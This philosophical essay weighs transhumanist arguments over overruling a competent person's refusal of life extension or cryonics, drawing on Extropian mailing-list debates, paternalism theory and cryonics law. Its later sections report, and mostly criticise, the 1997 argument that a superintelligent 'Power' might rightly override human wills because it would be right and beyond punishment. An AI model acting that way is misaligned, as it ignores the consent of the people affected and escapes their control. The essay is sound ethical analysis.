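# May a wiser agent overrule a person's choice to age and die? Objective morality and individual choice in transhumanist ethics

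## The two commitments and how they conflict

Transhumanism is a movement to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death, through technology. Most transhumanists believe that ageing and death are bad, and most also believe that people should make their own decisions about their lives. These commitments are compatible as long as people want to go on living, but they conflict when someone accepts old age and death and a wiser agent judges that this is a mistake.

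Suppose Agnes, a retired midwife of eighty, is offered a safe, free treatment that would stop her ageing and restore the health she had at thirty, for as long as she kept taking it. She has read about it, discussed it with her doctor and her children, and turned it down. She is not depressed, and nobody is pressuring her. She thinks a life should have an end, and that hers has been a good one. Suppose also that an agent could give her the treatment in her sleep. The agent could be a doctor, a state, or a machine far more intelligent than any human. It knows everything Agnes knows and much more, wants the best for her, and believes she is wrong.

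If the agent treats her anyway, it overrides her, meaning that it acts on her for her own good and against her decision about her own life. Arguing with her is not an override, because she still makes the decision. Stopping her from hurting somebody else is not an override either, and nearly everyone permits it for quite different reasons.

### The movement and its vocabulary

The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but Max More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* dates the modern philosophy to an essay More wrote in 1990. More was president of the Extropy Institute and the leading writer among the Extropians, a largely libertarian transhumanist movement that began in the late 1980s and held much of its debate on an internet mailing list. The Observer (1995) listed Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, comic books and science fiction among the movement's influences. The broader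 World Transhumanist Association later brought together groups from many countries, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote up its answers to common questions.

*The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) describes cryonics as storing people at very low temperatures when medicine cannot save them and doctors have declared them legally dead, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Nobody can revive these patients today. Revival would depend on the cold preserving enough of the brain's structure for a future technique to repair the damage.

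Uploading would move a mind from the brain to a computer, for instance by scanning the connections between neurons in fine detail and running the same computations on a machine. People disagree about whether the person would survive the move. Max More reports that most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism, the view that a mental state consists in its causal role, so a system made of other material could have the same state.

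The Singularity is a conjectured point at which minds smarter than humans take control of events. Bostrom describes a feedback loop in which intelligent systems design more intelligent ones, each round faster than the last, until the world changes almost beyond recognition within months or even hours. People on the mailing lists of the 1990s called a mind far more intelligent than humans a Power, as Vernor Vinge had in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A Power is the extreme version of the agent at Agnes's bedside, because if anyone could know better than Agnes what is good for her, a Power could.

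### The creed of choice

The sixth of the seven principles in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) is self-direction, which holds that individuals should run their own lives. "We decide for ourselves in what ways to change or to stay the same," More writes. He rejects coercion both for the good of the whole and for "the paternalistic protection of the individual". The 1995 version already contains this ban word for word, though it has no heading for self-direction. More (1996), in a message to the mailing list, was still planning to make self-direction one component of a larger principle of self-ownership.

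More states the other commitment in the same document, where he writes of "the absurdity of meekly accepting" natural limits to the lifespan. On the Extropian view, therefore, Agnes is doing something absurd, but nobody may stop her. More acknowledges that some Extropians feel strongly about improving other people, but he accepts only voluntary means.

Both commitments also appear in *The Transhumanist Declaration*, which Baily, Sandberg and twenty colleagues (1998), including More and Bostrom, first drafted. In the version that the board of Humanity+ adopted in 2009, the first article expresses the hope of overcoming ageing, and the last supports "wide personal choice" over life extension, cryonics and other techniques. The last article lists only techniques that a person might want to use. No clause in the Declaration covers a person who wants none of them, so Agnes would have to rely on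 its general call to respect autonomy and individual rights.

The missing clause comes from the idea of morphological freedom. More had used the phrase in 1993 for the ability to change one's bodily form through technology, and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned it into a right. *Morphological Freedom* (Sandberg, 2013), a 2001 talk later printed in a collection, derives this right from more familiar ones. People have a right to live and to seek happiness. They disagree about what happiness is, so they need freedom to pursue it in their own ways. Freedom is of little use to someone whose body others control, so people also have a right to their bodies. A right to modify the body follows from that right and freedom together. This negative right forbids interference but obliges nobody to help, so it protects refusing change as firmly as it protects choosing it. Humanity+'s later *The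 Transhumanist Manifesto* also includes protection against coerced augmentation.

Sandberg tests the right with the case of a national health service official who could save money by curing disabled people whether or not they want it. Many of them do want a cure. Others have built their lives and identities around their disability and would see a compulsory cure as an attack, even if the official meant well. When a reader on the mailing list admired the idea of a "right to remain handicapped", Sandberg (2001) replied that the right was important to remember. The idea could easily be extended to a right to remain mortal.

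How far the right protects Agnes depends on what grounds it, and Sandberg's later work is less favourable to her. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg takes from the philosopher Patrick Hopkins three ways of grounding such a right: in human nature, in a person's interests, or in autonomy. If the right rests on interests, it does not cover choices that defeat the chooser's own interests, such as wishing to lower one's mental capacity permanently. Old age has that effect on many people, as death does on everyone. Grounding the right in autonomy helps Agnes more, but Sandberg still excludes changes that undermine autonomy, and an opponent could argue that dying undermines it most thoroughly. He also considers a more radical view, on which people have a duty to move towards posthumanity (a condition well beyond present human capacities). A person who hesitates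 would then be failing the species, and Sandberg concludes that the open-ended right does not survive such a duty.

Bostrom's essay "Transhumanist Values" also supports both commitments. He argues that human life today covers a tiny part of the possible ways of living, and that some of the rest may be extremely valuable. He also holds that nobody may impose one standard on everyone, because people differ about what would improve them and some prefer to stay as they are. But as Sandberg points out, Bostrom also has in mind states whose value is hidden from us now, and which we would want to want if we knew them properly. That is a reason to leave people free to explore, but also a reason to suspect that Agnes cannot see what she is turning down.

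Bostrom clearly holds that death should be voluntary. If some people would still choose to die, he regrets their choice but insists that others must respect it. He also considers voluntary euthanasia under informed consent a basic human right.

### Why death would be bad for her

The usual justification for Bostrom's regret is the deprivation argument. Epicurus had claimed that death cannot harm us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. Thomas Nagel, in his essay "Death" (1970), answered that a loss can be bad for someone without being an unpleasant experience. On this argument, a person's death is bad for her if the longer life she would otherwise have had would have held more good for her than the life she has if she dies then, and it is bad by the difference.

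Nagel describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. He does not mind his condition, since his carers meet all the wishes he has left. Most people would still say that something terrible has happened to him. If they are right, a person can be content despite having lost something, so Agnes's peace with dying does not settle whether dying is bad for her.

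If ageing can be cured, Agnes would lose perhaps centuries of good health by dying at eighty-five, whereas without a cure she might lose only a few frail years. Bostrom reckons that 150,000 people die every day, and that a week's delay in life-extension technology therefore means about a million avoidable deaths. He uses "deathism" to mean philosophies that console people by presenting death from old age as good. He thinks these philosophies did little harm while nobody could do anything about ageing, but have become "dangerous, indeed fatal" because they teach people to be passive when they could act.

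However, the argument holds only if the extra years would be good *for her*. If Agnes would find them empty, death takes nothing from her. Nagel's comparison alone does not establish whether the value of those years lies in how they would feel, in whether she wants them, or in something else. It also does not establish what others may do to her. When Bostrom lists saving lives among the transhumanist priorities, he adds in brackets that he means the lives of those who want to live.

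### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. People often leave out the limit Mill added, that if the fall is only a risk and not a certainty, a mentally competent adult should only be warned, since he alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

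The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism, most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is uninformed, coerced or made without competence, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism permits interference with an informed, competent and voluntary choice because it is bad for the chooser. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which he thought hardly deserved the name, and rejected the hard kind as a basis for criminal law.

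To treat Agnes in her sleep would be hard paternalism. She knows about the bridge, so to speak, and she is crossing anyway.

Bostrom suspects many of death's apologists of some hypocrisy, and he hopes and expects that they would choose a fresh start in good health over growing old if they were really offered it. He may well be right about people who have never had the offer, in which case what they say about death in advance is weak evidence of what they want. But Agnes has had the offer. To treat her refusal as a soft case, the agent would have to argue that a lifetime of deathist consolation has corrupted her judgement, and that she would agree to the treatment if she could think clearly. Such a claim might sometimes be true, but the test of competence has to be one that Agnes could pass and still refuse. If refusal itself counts as the sign of unclear thinking, nobody can ever refuse competently,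 and soft paternalism permits everything that hard paternalism does.

### Objective morality and a person's good

Saying that Agnes is mistaken assumes there is a truth she could be mistaken about. Objective morality, if it exists, is moral truth that holds regardless of what anyone wants or believes. Some transhumanists believed in it, including the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected superhuman minds to discover it. But transhumanists never shared a common doctrine. More observes that they disagree about the basis of their values far more than about knowledge or the nature of the mind, and he expressly declines to present the Extropian Principles as "absolute truths or universal values".

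On the opposing view, a person's good depends on what she wants. In the simplest version, growing old and dying is what is good for Agnes because she wants it, and even the wisest agent has nothing to correct. Few people hold this version, because people can want things under false impressions, like Mill's man at the bridge. In a more careful version, her good depends on what she would want if she knew more and thought better. Her good still depends on her, but she can be wrong about it, and an agent with more knowledge could be right.

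So the case for override neither requires objective morality nor follows from it. "A longer life would be better for Agnes" is a claim about her good, while "others may force it on her" is a claim about what others may do. Even if both are objective matters, the first could be true and the second false, because it may be objectively wrong to overrule a competent adult.

### The argument for override in four steps

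An argument for treating Agnes against her will, or for any other override, has to get through four steps:

1. There is a fact about what is good for her, which her own decision can miss.
2. The agent knows that fact.
3. The gain to her outweighs the wrong of overruling her.
4. This agent is entitled to act.

Even if the first step is true and more life would be good for Agnes, the agent still has to know that. Some common arguments for free choice rely on the limits of human judgment, so they protect her less the wiser the agent is. "In practice," Bostrom writes, competent adults are "usually the best judges" of their own good, and he derives individual freedom from that. But "in practice" and "usually" allow for exceptions, and a Power might be one, since the claim is a generalisation about humans judging other humans. More rejects rule by experts on the ground that no group of them can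 understand a society of "individuals like themselves", but a Power would not be like the rest of us.

They do not vanish, though. Sandberg notes that much of the value of a changed body is private to the person who has it, and hard or impossible to compare between people. An agent might know everything about the chemistry of ageing and still have to guess what living past two hundred would be like for a woman who never wanted to live that long. It could also be confident but wrong, and Agnes would have no way to tell.

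If the agent does know, the third step weighs centuries of good life against a single violation. Enough good years will outweigh the violation, however serious, if it can be weighed like any other harm. Sandberg denies that it can, saying it is never acceptable to overrule someone's right to life or morphological freedom, whatever the social circumstances. But he later concedes, in discussing dangerous enhancements, that freedom of action does not always take priority over a person's interest in having a life. An advocate of override can build on that concession by arguing that death is final, whereas Agnes could stop the treatment later and start to age again. On this argument, treating her once takes very little from her. But the same argument applies the next day and every day after it, and an agent that acted on it each time would never let her die, making the small wrong permanent. She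 would also have refused those extra years, which could make them worth less to her and so reduce the gain.

The fourth step concerns the agent's standing to intervene. People often judge that somebody is acting wrongly without concluding that they, or anyone, may step in. Bostrom thinks one can argue that parents have a moral responsibility to use safe genetic screening for their children's good, yet he would leave the choice to their conscience and involve the law only in extreme cases. If a moral duty towards a child does not automatically justify enforcement, a mistake about one's own life hardly does. Sandberg adds that individuals may err as often as governments do, but their errors affect only themselves, while a central power's errors affect a whole society. An agent that overrides Agnes will presumably override everyone like her, so any mistake it makes would affect them all.

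More also argues that compulsion breeds ignorance by cutting the link between what people choose and what happens to them. This argument holds however wise the agent is, because it concerns the effect on the person compelled. But it applies poorly to death, because Extropians are supposed to benefit from their shortcomings as well as their successes, and if dying is a mistake, Agnes will not be alive to benefit from it.

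Bostrom thinks others should regret the choice of death but respect it. He accepts the first step and stops at a later one, but he does not say which. If he stops at the third step, because the wrong of overruling Agnes outweighs what she would gain, a long enough life might change the answer. If he stops at the fourth, because no one has the authority to make her live, the length of the life does not matter.

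## A relative who refuses cryonics

In August 1997, members of the Extropians' mailing list argued about their own relatives who refused cryonics and so, like Agnes, turned down a chance of more life. Suppose your mother has always said she wants an ordinary burial. She dies, and you have the money to freeze her instead. Should you do it?

The argument grew out of a post about religion. In *Extropy in the personal sphere*, Brent Allsop (1997) wrote that he grew up in the Mormon church and kept its missionary habits after he stopped believing its promises. He warned friends and family that anyone who failed to arrange cryonic preservation was choosing death, and that in a thousand years everybody would know who had been right. He proposed nothing stronger than warning them. He realised that even this went against the Extropian custom of letting others choose, but he did not want to be the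 only one of them who could come back.

Den Otter (1997), a Dutch member, went further in a reply the same day under the same title. He called tolerance one of the weakest points of transhumanist ideologies. Free choice would suit a society of rational individuals, he argued, but most people were "a bit like dumb kids", and he thought it perfectly acceptable to restrict their freedom to keep them from harm. If he had the power, he would certainly freeze friends and relatives who did not want it. "Reason overrides free choice," he wrote. He said they would thank him later, and if they didn't, they could still kill themselves. He signed off with "Amen" and a joke about the future masters of the universe, so some of this was presumably showmanship, but he went on defending the position for days. By 8 August the thread was titled "Freedom or death?", and den Otter was asking everyone how far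 they would go to save a reluctant loved one.

### Kidnapping and murder

He also argued that murder is worse than kidnapping because nobody can undo it. Many people oppose the death penalty for the same reason, he pointed out, since a court may have judged wrongly. He concluded that the choice about a reluctant relative was easy. Michael Butler (1997) quoted this argument in *PLONK and some other words* to attack it.

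The reasoning compares two mistakes. Den Otter might freeze a woman who was right to refuse. If she revives, she will have suffered a delay and an indignity, but she can then end her life. Or he might bury a woman who would have been glad to live again, which could never be undone. If he can't tell whether his relative is right to refuse, he should freeze her, because that mistake can be remedied. This argument doesn't require him to be wiser than she is. He only has to suspect that she might be wrong, whereas an agent who overrules Agnes has to know that she is.

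However, a son who gives his mother the burial she asked for has not murdered her. She died of something else, and he respected her refusal of cryonics. The death penalty is also a poor parallel, because its opponents object to killing people who want to live. Butler opposed executions for the same reason as den Otter, but still asked whether life or liberty was the more important right, and "To whom, when and why?" He thought anyone who answered "life" unconditionally lacked at least one kind of compassion.

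Butler then proposed a test. He asked how much somebody would have to pay you to guarantee that you wouldn't interfere with their choice to die. He argued that if you can name a figure, you have established what you think that person's liberty is worth. He also asked whether you would sign a contract to pay him that amount if he chose to die and you brought him back anyway.

The figure measures how much the rescuer values preventing the death, not the value of the other person's liberty. Refusing to name a figure proves little either, since no decent parent would accept money to let a toddler walk into traffic. The contract is a better test, because Den Otter expects the people he saves to thank him and so ought to be willing to compensate those who don't. But only a revived person can collect. As revival becomes less likely, he has less reason to interfere, but he also risks less money by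 promising compensation.

In an earlier message (1997), Butler allowed that principles and self-government have to give way in "lifeboat scenarios." He added that declaring such an emergency is risky, partly because other people may wrongly believe you. In the later message, he ended his side of the conversation by telling den Otter to grow up and writing "Plonk," the Usenet word for blocking a correspondent.

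### Rescue by default

In his reply to den Otter's question in *Freedom or death?* (1997), Allsop said he hoped to set aside funds for reluctant friends and relatives, and that he often asked them whether they would accept preservation if someone else paid. Their answers would show whether they objected to the price or to preservation itself. A person can also object to both. A list member from the Netherlands (1997) wrote that September that the low probability of full recovery did not justify the financial sacrifice, but also cared less about living forever than about doing what they loved, "even if it kills me". A gift would remove only the financial part of this person's objection.

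Allsop would have paid for everybody if he could, and he wanted rescue to be the default. He noted that paramedics at an accident try to save whoever is there, and a person who does not want their help has to specifically refuse it. This comparison preserves the right to refuse cryonics but puts the burden on the person refusing. Paramedics, however, can presume consent because nearly everyone they treat wants to live and would accept their methods. Hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, so the presumption that a stranger wants it would usually be wrong.

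His other comparison, to Mormon religious ordinances for the dead, is more awkward for him. Mormons perform these ordinances unless someone specifically asks them not to, and Allsop mentioned, with a wink, that some Jews had complained about ordinances for people killed in the Holocaust. The dead could not opt out, so the living had to object for them. A right to decline protects only people who learn about the default while they can still opt out.

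Thau (2020) starts from the philosopher Allen Buchanan's argument that states may have a right, or even a duty, to promote enhancements that could greatly increase human wellbeing. A state could promote cryonics by publicising it or paying for it, without forcing it on anyone, including den Otter's relatives.

### A boy of seventeen

Allsop had been struggling with what a parent should do in a harder case. Jeff, who is about 17, has always said that he does not want cryonic preservation. An accident kills him instantly, so he can neither confirm nor withdraw his refusal. His brain is intact, a cryonics team happens to be there, and money is not a problem.

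The team and the funds are in place, so only Jeff's refusal prevents his cryopreservation. He may have meant it, or, like many 17-year-olds, he may never have thought seriously about dying. Hal Finney (1997), replying in the same thread, compared the case to that of a child who is becoming addicted to a harmful drug, or who is depressed and suicidal. He would use coercion if his child were 10 but would probably limit himself to persuasion if the child were 30, and he called 17 "a gray area". He also quoted the lawyers' saying that hard cases make bad law, which he took as advice not to look for fundamental principles in such areas, because the details obscure them.

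Finney's scale uses age as a rough measure of competence. His own comparisons suggest that this measure is incomplete, since many people would stop a severely depressed man of 30 from killing himself, and their reason would be his depression. If refusing cryonics were a symptom of a similar condition, overriding the refusal would be soft paternalism at any age. Jeff's refusal has lasted his whole life, so it looks more like a view he holds than a symptom.

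Persuasion sometimes works on adults. Allsop (1997), in *Which cryonics org?*, reported that the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had joined Alcor, a cryonics organisation, after "years of prodding from friends". Although their friends pressed them, both men made the decision themselves.

Eric Watt Forste (1997) doubted that one adult could ever know absolutely what was good for another. Allsop had said that force might be acceptable if you knew absolutely what was right for someone, as a mother does when she stops her toddler from wandering into a busy street. Forste thought it telling that Allsop had needed a parent and child for his example. Allsop was also sure that a few people knew better than he did what was good for him. Forste answered that this might be so, but only Allsop could know for sure which people he trusted in this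 way. He provisionally defined an adult as someone who has decided that they can find authorities more trustworthy than their parents.

Forste went too far when he wrote that "it's still you and no one else who knows what is best for you". People have to decide for themselves whom to trust, but they often trust the wrong adviser. Yet even if den Otter does understand cryonics better than his mother, she can check that only by using her own judgement, which he proposes to set aside in order to rescue her. Butler quoted with approval an earlier message arguing that self-ownership is so important precisely because some people understand things that others cannot yet grasp.

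The definition of adulthood is also less stable than Forste's argument requires. Den Otter had already called most people dumb kids, and Forste mentioned Linda Nagata's novel *Deception Well*, in which a city regards only people over about 120 as "real people" and calls everyone younger an "ado", short for adolescent. If lives grow long enough, a woman of 80 could be considered a child by her neighbours.

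Forste declined to take a position on Jeff's case because he had no children and considered children's rights beyond his expertise. For adults, he argued that wanting to die is not in itself evidence of insanity, and that nobody should force suspension on an adult of sound mind who has clearly refused it.

### The odds of revival and the freedom to refuse

Den Otter's argument is strong because it leaves a remedy. In 1999 a list member who signed as 'gene applied the same reasoning to himself. He wrote that he could always kill himself if he disliked the future he woke up in, but that death was an irreversible decision. That is a reasonable gamble for a man who wants to take it, but whether he may take it for his mother depends on how likely she is to wake up and what she could do then.

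*Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, a paper about ending terminally ill patients' lives early to preserve them, describes the cryonics procedure. A team restores circulation as far as possible, cools the patient in ice water to below 10°C, and replaces the blood with a solution that limits ice formation. The team then stores the patient in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where chemical change practically stops. Scientists can test whether cold halts decay and whether the solution limits ice, but it is much harder to test whether enough of the person survives the process. Some evidence is encouraging, including a finding that nematode worms kept long-term memories after revival, but *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia* puts the odds of success at "very low at the moment".

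Low odds of revival weaken the case for overriding a refusal more than the case for choosing cryonics. Suppose, for illustration, that one patient in a hundred will revive, and that half of the unwilling ones would be glad. A rescuer who freezes two hundred unwilling people can then expect to bring back two, one grateful and one not. The other 198 stay dead and do not get the burials they wanted. Den Otter could reply that the grateful one may live for thousands of years, which makes even a slight chance worth taking. But if the possible benefit is large enough, that calculation justifies forcing any treatment on anybody, however unlikely it is to work, including treatments that nobody has a good reason to believe in.

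Revival might also succeed only in part. A patient could wake with no memory of her earlier life. *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia* accepts that the person she used to be would then be dead, although somebody with a life worth living would have taken her place. The paper calls this better than ordinary death, and some people who choose cryonics may agree. But if this happened to the woman who refused, her son would have overruled her for the benefit of a stranger, and the stranger's gratitude would not be evidence that his mother had been wrong.

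Butler once wrote a story, a poor one by his own account, in which a team in the far future revives the novelist Ayn Rand. As soon as she is well enough to get about and understands that they revived her without consulting her, she kills herself. The team has revived her before, and she has killed herself every time. They do not understand why, and they keep trying.

The story's Rand has the freedom den Otter promised, but it does not help her. Her revivers could use his argument to defend each new attempt, because her latest death is as irreversible as the one before unless they act. To stop, they would have to accept her refusal as final at some point, and den Otter would then have to explain why a refusal after revival counts when a refusal before death did not. His best answer is that the revived woman is better informed because she has seen the future she was turning down. That would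 justify one revival at most. It also assumes that her revivers would let her die, and people with the technology to revive the dead could presumably also prevent a suicide. Thau mentions the worry that whoever revives the preserved might inflict suffering on them, in which case being unable to die would matter even more.

Even a reliable exit does not restore what she had before, because she could have died without doing anything and now has to kill herself, which she may think a sin or find unbearable. Freezing may also interfere with something she hopes for after death. According to *Self and other, and cryonics*, a message to the list from July 1997, the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein turned down cryonics near the end of his life by asking how he could know that it wouldn't interfere with reincarnation. (Butler remembered the word as "immortality".) A rescuer who thinks death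 is simply the end will see no loss in this, but Heinlein could not, while frozen, have recovered whatever he believed he was losing.

By February 1998 den Otter had argued, in a passage that Darren Reynolds (1998) quoted on the list, that the only rational reason to want to die was unbearable suffering, and that revival would cure it. He concluded that you should save people you care about even if they did not want it "at this time", because freedom of choice did not apply to the mentally ill or to small children. On this view, a healthy revived person has no rational reason to die. If she asks to die anyway, den Otter has a reason to treat her again, so his own argument makes the promise that she could kill herself later worth very little.

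### Wishes about a dead body

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), who otherwise told den Otter to respect other people's decisions, noted that freezing takes place after death and so is not really kidnapping. This seems to help den Otter, since he would only be moving a corpse, but he cannot use the point and keep his argument about murder, because burying his mother destroys nobody if she is already dead. Many cryonicists avoid this problem with an information-theoretic definition of death, on which a person is not dead while the information in her brain is still recoverable in principle. On that definition, den Otter's mother would be a patient, and freezing her against her wishes would mean treating her after she had refused treatment.

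People also have wishes about what happens after they are certainly dead, and others usually honour them, partly because they want their own wishes honoured too. American law gives these wishes some force. Cryonics organisations there can receive a body as an anatomical gift, as medical schools do. The Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act of 2006, a model law that most states have adopted, lets people refuse donation in advance as well as agree to it. An adult's signed refusal bars everyone else from donating the body, unless the refusal provides otherwise. A spoken refusal counts only if the person makes it during a terminal illness or injury, to at least two adults, one of them disinterested.

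So a mother who puts her refusal in writing binds her children. If she only said it aloud, even for thirty years, the 2006 Act does not stop them from overriding her, although the 1987 version barred relatives from making a gift if they knew of "contrary indications" from the dead person. The Act also has a rule that fits Jeff's case. A parent may revoke a refusal signed by a child who died as a minor, but not one signed by an adult son. Legislators had to draw a line somewhere, and theirs lets relatives override a refusal in some cases within Finney's grey area but not in others.

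Relatives also have to respect a recorded wish *for* preservation. Orville Richardson of Iowa had signed up with Alcor, but his brother and sister buried him, and in 2010 the Iowa Court of Appeals ruled that they had to consent to his disinterment. Children have less protection when they want cryonics. De Wolf's *Is That What Love is?* describes a divorced father who would not approve cryonics arrangements for his minor children, although the children and their mother strongly wanted them.

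In practice, the default is usually the opposite of Allsop's. Dean (2013), in *inside the immortality business*, lists insurance policies to settle, legal documents to notarise and relatives to appease, all well before death. Someone who never signed up has done none of this, and if a relative offers to pay after the death, the person who died has not consented.

In 1997, even a recorded wish to be preserved could go unfulfilled. In *Freedom or Death?*, Rick Knight (1997) responded to Allsop's story about Jeff by asking how an emergency crew would recognise somebody who did want preservation. Alcor supplied a bracelet or pendant and a wallet card. Hara Ra (1997), a member who had added a bright red folder of instructions, reported that ambulance crews would follow such instructions if they noticed them and the instructions did not interfere with saving lives. In *Deathwatch !*, Den Otter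 (1997) warned that medical staff might not respect a cryonicist's choice. Five days earlier, he had told the list that reason overrides free choice, an argument that a doctor who considered cryonics irrational could have used to justify overruling that choice.

### Thomas Donaldson's lawsuit

The mathematician Thomas Donaldson had the opposite problem from den Otter's relatives. *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia* recounts that doctors diagnosed him with a malignant brain tumour in 1988. He had already arranged his own preservation, but the tumour was likely to destroy parts of his brain before it killed him, and a team could legally begin only after his death. In 1990 he sued the Attorney General of California for the right to start earlier, while his brain was still intact. He appealed to autonomy, arguing that the decision about his own life and death was his to make.

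In *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp* (1992), the California Court of Appeal held that Donaldson had no constitutional right to an assisted death. It accepted that a person may refuse treatment, but distinguished this from having others help him die, because the state could not reliably judge the helpers' motives or rule out undue influence. This worry about abuse would apply even if Donaldson's own reasoning was flawless. Later patients have had to work within the same limits. Kim Suozzi, who learned in 2011 that she had brain cancer, refused food and fluids to hasten her legal death, although this can leave the body in a worse state for preservation.

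A consistent defender of self-direction would side with Donaldson and with the mother who wants a burial. Sandberg's right to one's own body also covers both of them, since Donaldson had willing helpers and needed the state not to interfere with them. Den Otter would have helped Donaldson and frozen the mother so that both would live longer, and Donaldson's own wishes would have made no difference.

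The court's caution was nevertheless close to den Otter's. Both wanted to prevent an irreversible loss, but they disagreed about which act would cause it. The state thought that stopping Donaldson's heart would kill him and that waiting would keep his options open. Donaldson believed that the tumour was destroying him and that cold storage would preserve what was left. The rule of choosing the reversible mistake could not settle this, because he and the state disagreed about which mistake was reversible.

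Donaldson's cancer went into remission, and he did not enter cryonic storage until 2006. If he had won and gone ahead in 1990, he would have given up about sixteen years of life for a small chance of revival. The outcome favours the court's decision, though the judges had no more reason than he did to expect him to live that long.

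## Superhuman minds that would know what is right

Den Otter had asked the list, rhetorically, whether kidnapping or murder was the worse crime. On 11 August 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, replied that the question was not rhetorical. His position was that you cannot override the will of others and that death isn't that important. He could not guarantee that the Powers, meaning superhuman minds, would agree, but he pointed out that den Otter was not a Power.

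### Why humans may not overrule one another

One argument against den Otter is that he could be wrong without being able to tell. A man who freezes his unwilling mother may be deluded, or living in a simulation designed to trick him into this one bad decision. Forcing cryonics on people might also provoke a worldwide backlash against all technology. Yudkowsky concluded that humans have to respect opinions they find obscene or indefensible, including fatal ones.

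The other part concerns how people live together. They have conflicting goals and can't see into each other's heads, so they agree to respect one another's decisions. If den Otter may freeze his mother because he is sure he is right, then by the same reasoning a neighbour who is sure that cryonics is blasphemy may thaw her. Nearly everyone does better under a rule that applies however sure anyone feels. Yudkowsky added that if den Otter broke the rule, the rest of them would have to enforce it.

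Both considerations concern the position of whoever wants to overrule Agnes, so they apply even if she is quite wrong to refuse the treatment. Yudkowsky thought that a Power would be in a different position.

### Why a Power might

His example was uploading people against their will. No human could decree it, he wrote, but by the time it became possible, those doing it would no longer be human. People who coerce others have always claimed to be right, and nobody can trust the claim. Powers, however, "really *would* be right!" They would know right from wrong with no chance of error from madness or elaborate deception.

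Yudkowsky also doubted that game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, would apply to Powers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who cannot communicate each decide whether to betray the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they do worse than if both had kept silent. He described a solution from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which each prisoner pretends that the other's choice depends on his own. This pretence is useful between humans, but a Power would not need it, because it might be able to work out a human's entire reasoning in advance and then betray or cooperate as it liked. He thought humans could not punish it afterwards either.

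The point about punishment proves little. Agnes cannot retaliate against a doctor who treats her in her sleep, but that does not give the doctor permission. If people respect each other only because they fear the consequences, a Power has no reason to respect them, but neither does any human who is sure of not being caught. The point about error is more serious, because the chance of being wrong gives humans a real reason to hold back, and a mind that never erred would not have that reason. Even so, Yudkowsky said only that Powers *might* be able to override human wills ethically, and he called this a controversial opinion.

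### Free will above life

Yudkowsky quoted one of his own essays: "Over time, I've learned to value free will over human life." Death seemed to him too common and too simple to count as evil. A mind is enormously complex, and he used the term "causal density", then less than a week old, to mean that far more goes on in a mind than in the biological material that runs it. Death erases this structure, whereas perverting a mind leaves it running in a corrupted form, and he reserved the word "evil" for that. He admitted that he was relying on intuitions he could not yet put into words.

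Death being common does not make it less bad for each person who dies. This account of evil also does not fully justify the ban on overriding people. An agent that cures Agnes in her sleep has not perverted her mind, because she wakes in a younger body with the same beliefs and the same objection. An agent that rewrote her wishes until she welcomed the treatment would be doing what Yudkowsky called evil, but one that only ignored them would not. To condemn both, he needed a reason to think that overriding a person's decision about herself injures her even when it leaves her mind intact.

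### Identity as intention

One possible reason appears in *I intend, therefore I am (was Freedom or death)* (Crocker, 1997), from the next day. Crocker drew on talks at Extro3, an Extropian conference, where Max More had spoken about handing over memory, physical upkeep and even some personality traits to technological agents. What would be left as "you" was how you chose to use them. Crocker concluded that identity consists in goals, values and intentions. He argued that people fear death because it ends their ability to intend, so freedom is the goal and life is the means to it. If he could afford only one on his deathbed, he was inclined to choose a permanent website containing a lifetime of his values and goals over cryonic suspension.

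If Crocker is right, would overruling Agnes save her? Curing her against her will defeats one intention and leaves the rest. She still loves her children and holds the same opinions, and people often survive the defeat of their plans. But her intention to let her life end is important, since it probably shapes everything she still plans to do. Even if the agent frustrated it every day for centuries, it would be odd to call her dead. She would go on intending, but with no effect on the matter she cares about most.

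It would be just as odd to say that the agent had saved what made her Agnes. An agent that removed the wish would do worse by Crocker's standard, because the woman who woke up grateful would, to that extent, be a different person.

Crocker's premise that freedom is the goal and life the means could also be used to defend overriding Agnes's choice, since an agent might keep her alive so that she can go on making choices. Crocker could answer that values can outlast the person. He noted that people used to continue their identity by instilling their values in their children or fellow church members, and Agnes has presumably done some of that. But a daughter who shared all of Agnes's values would not be Agnes, so intentions cannot be the whole of identity.

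In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) later made the narrower suggestion that continuity of goals might be a key aspect of survival for software agents that can copy themselves, swap memories and redesign their personalities. He notes that survival is usually one of a human's goals. It is no longer one of Agnes's, at least not beyond an ordinary lifespan.

### An objective morality that nobody knows

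In December 1998 members of the list returned to the idea of minds that would know what was right. One of them, Paul Hughes, had said he would always choose survival over logic. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that anyone who put survival first was embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings". He thought people could be wrong about goals much as they can be wrong about what they see, for example when they believe the sun and moon are the same size. He wanted the real answers, and he expected to need a superintelligence to find them.

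Yudkowsky started by assuming that moral questions have unique answers that do not depend on the observer or on anyone's opinion. He also assumed that "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." In January 1999, under the name Externalism, he added that moral truth is probably as strange as quantum physics, since human instincts have no influence on it. When a correspondent asked how he knew that moral truth existed, he said that he didn't. He assumed only that some unknown difference between choices exists, because otherwise he could not choose intelligently.

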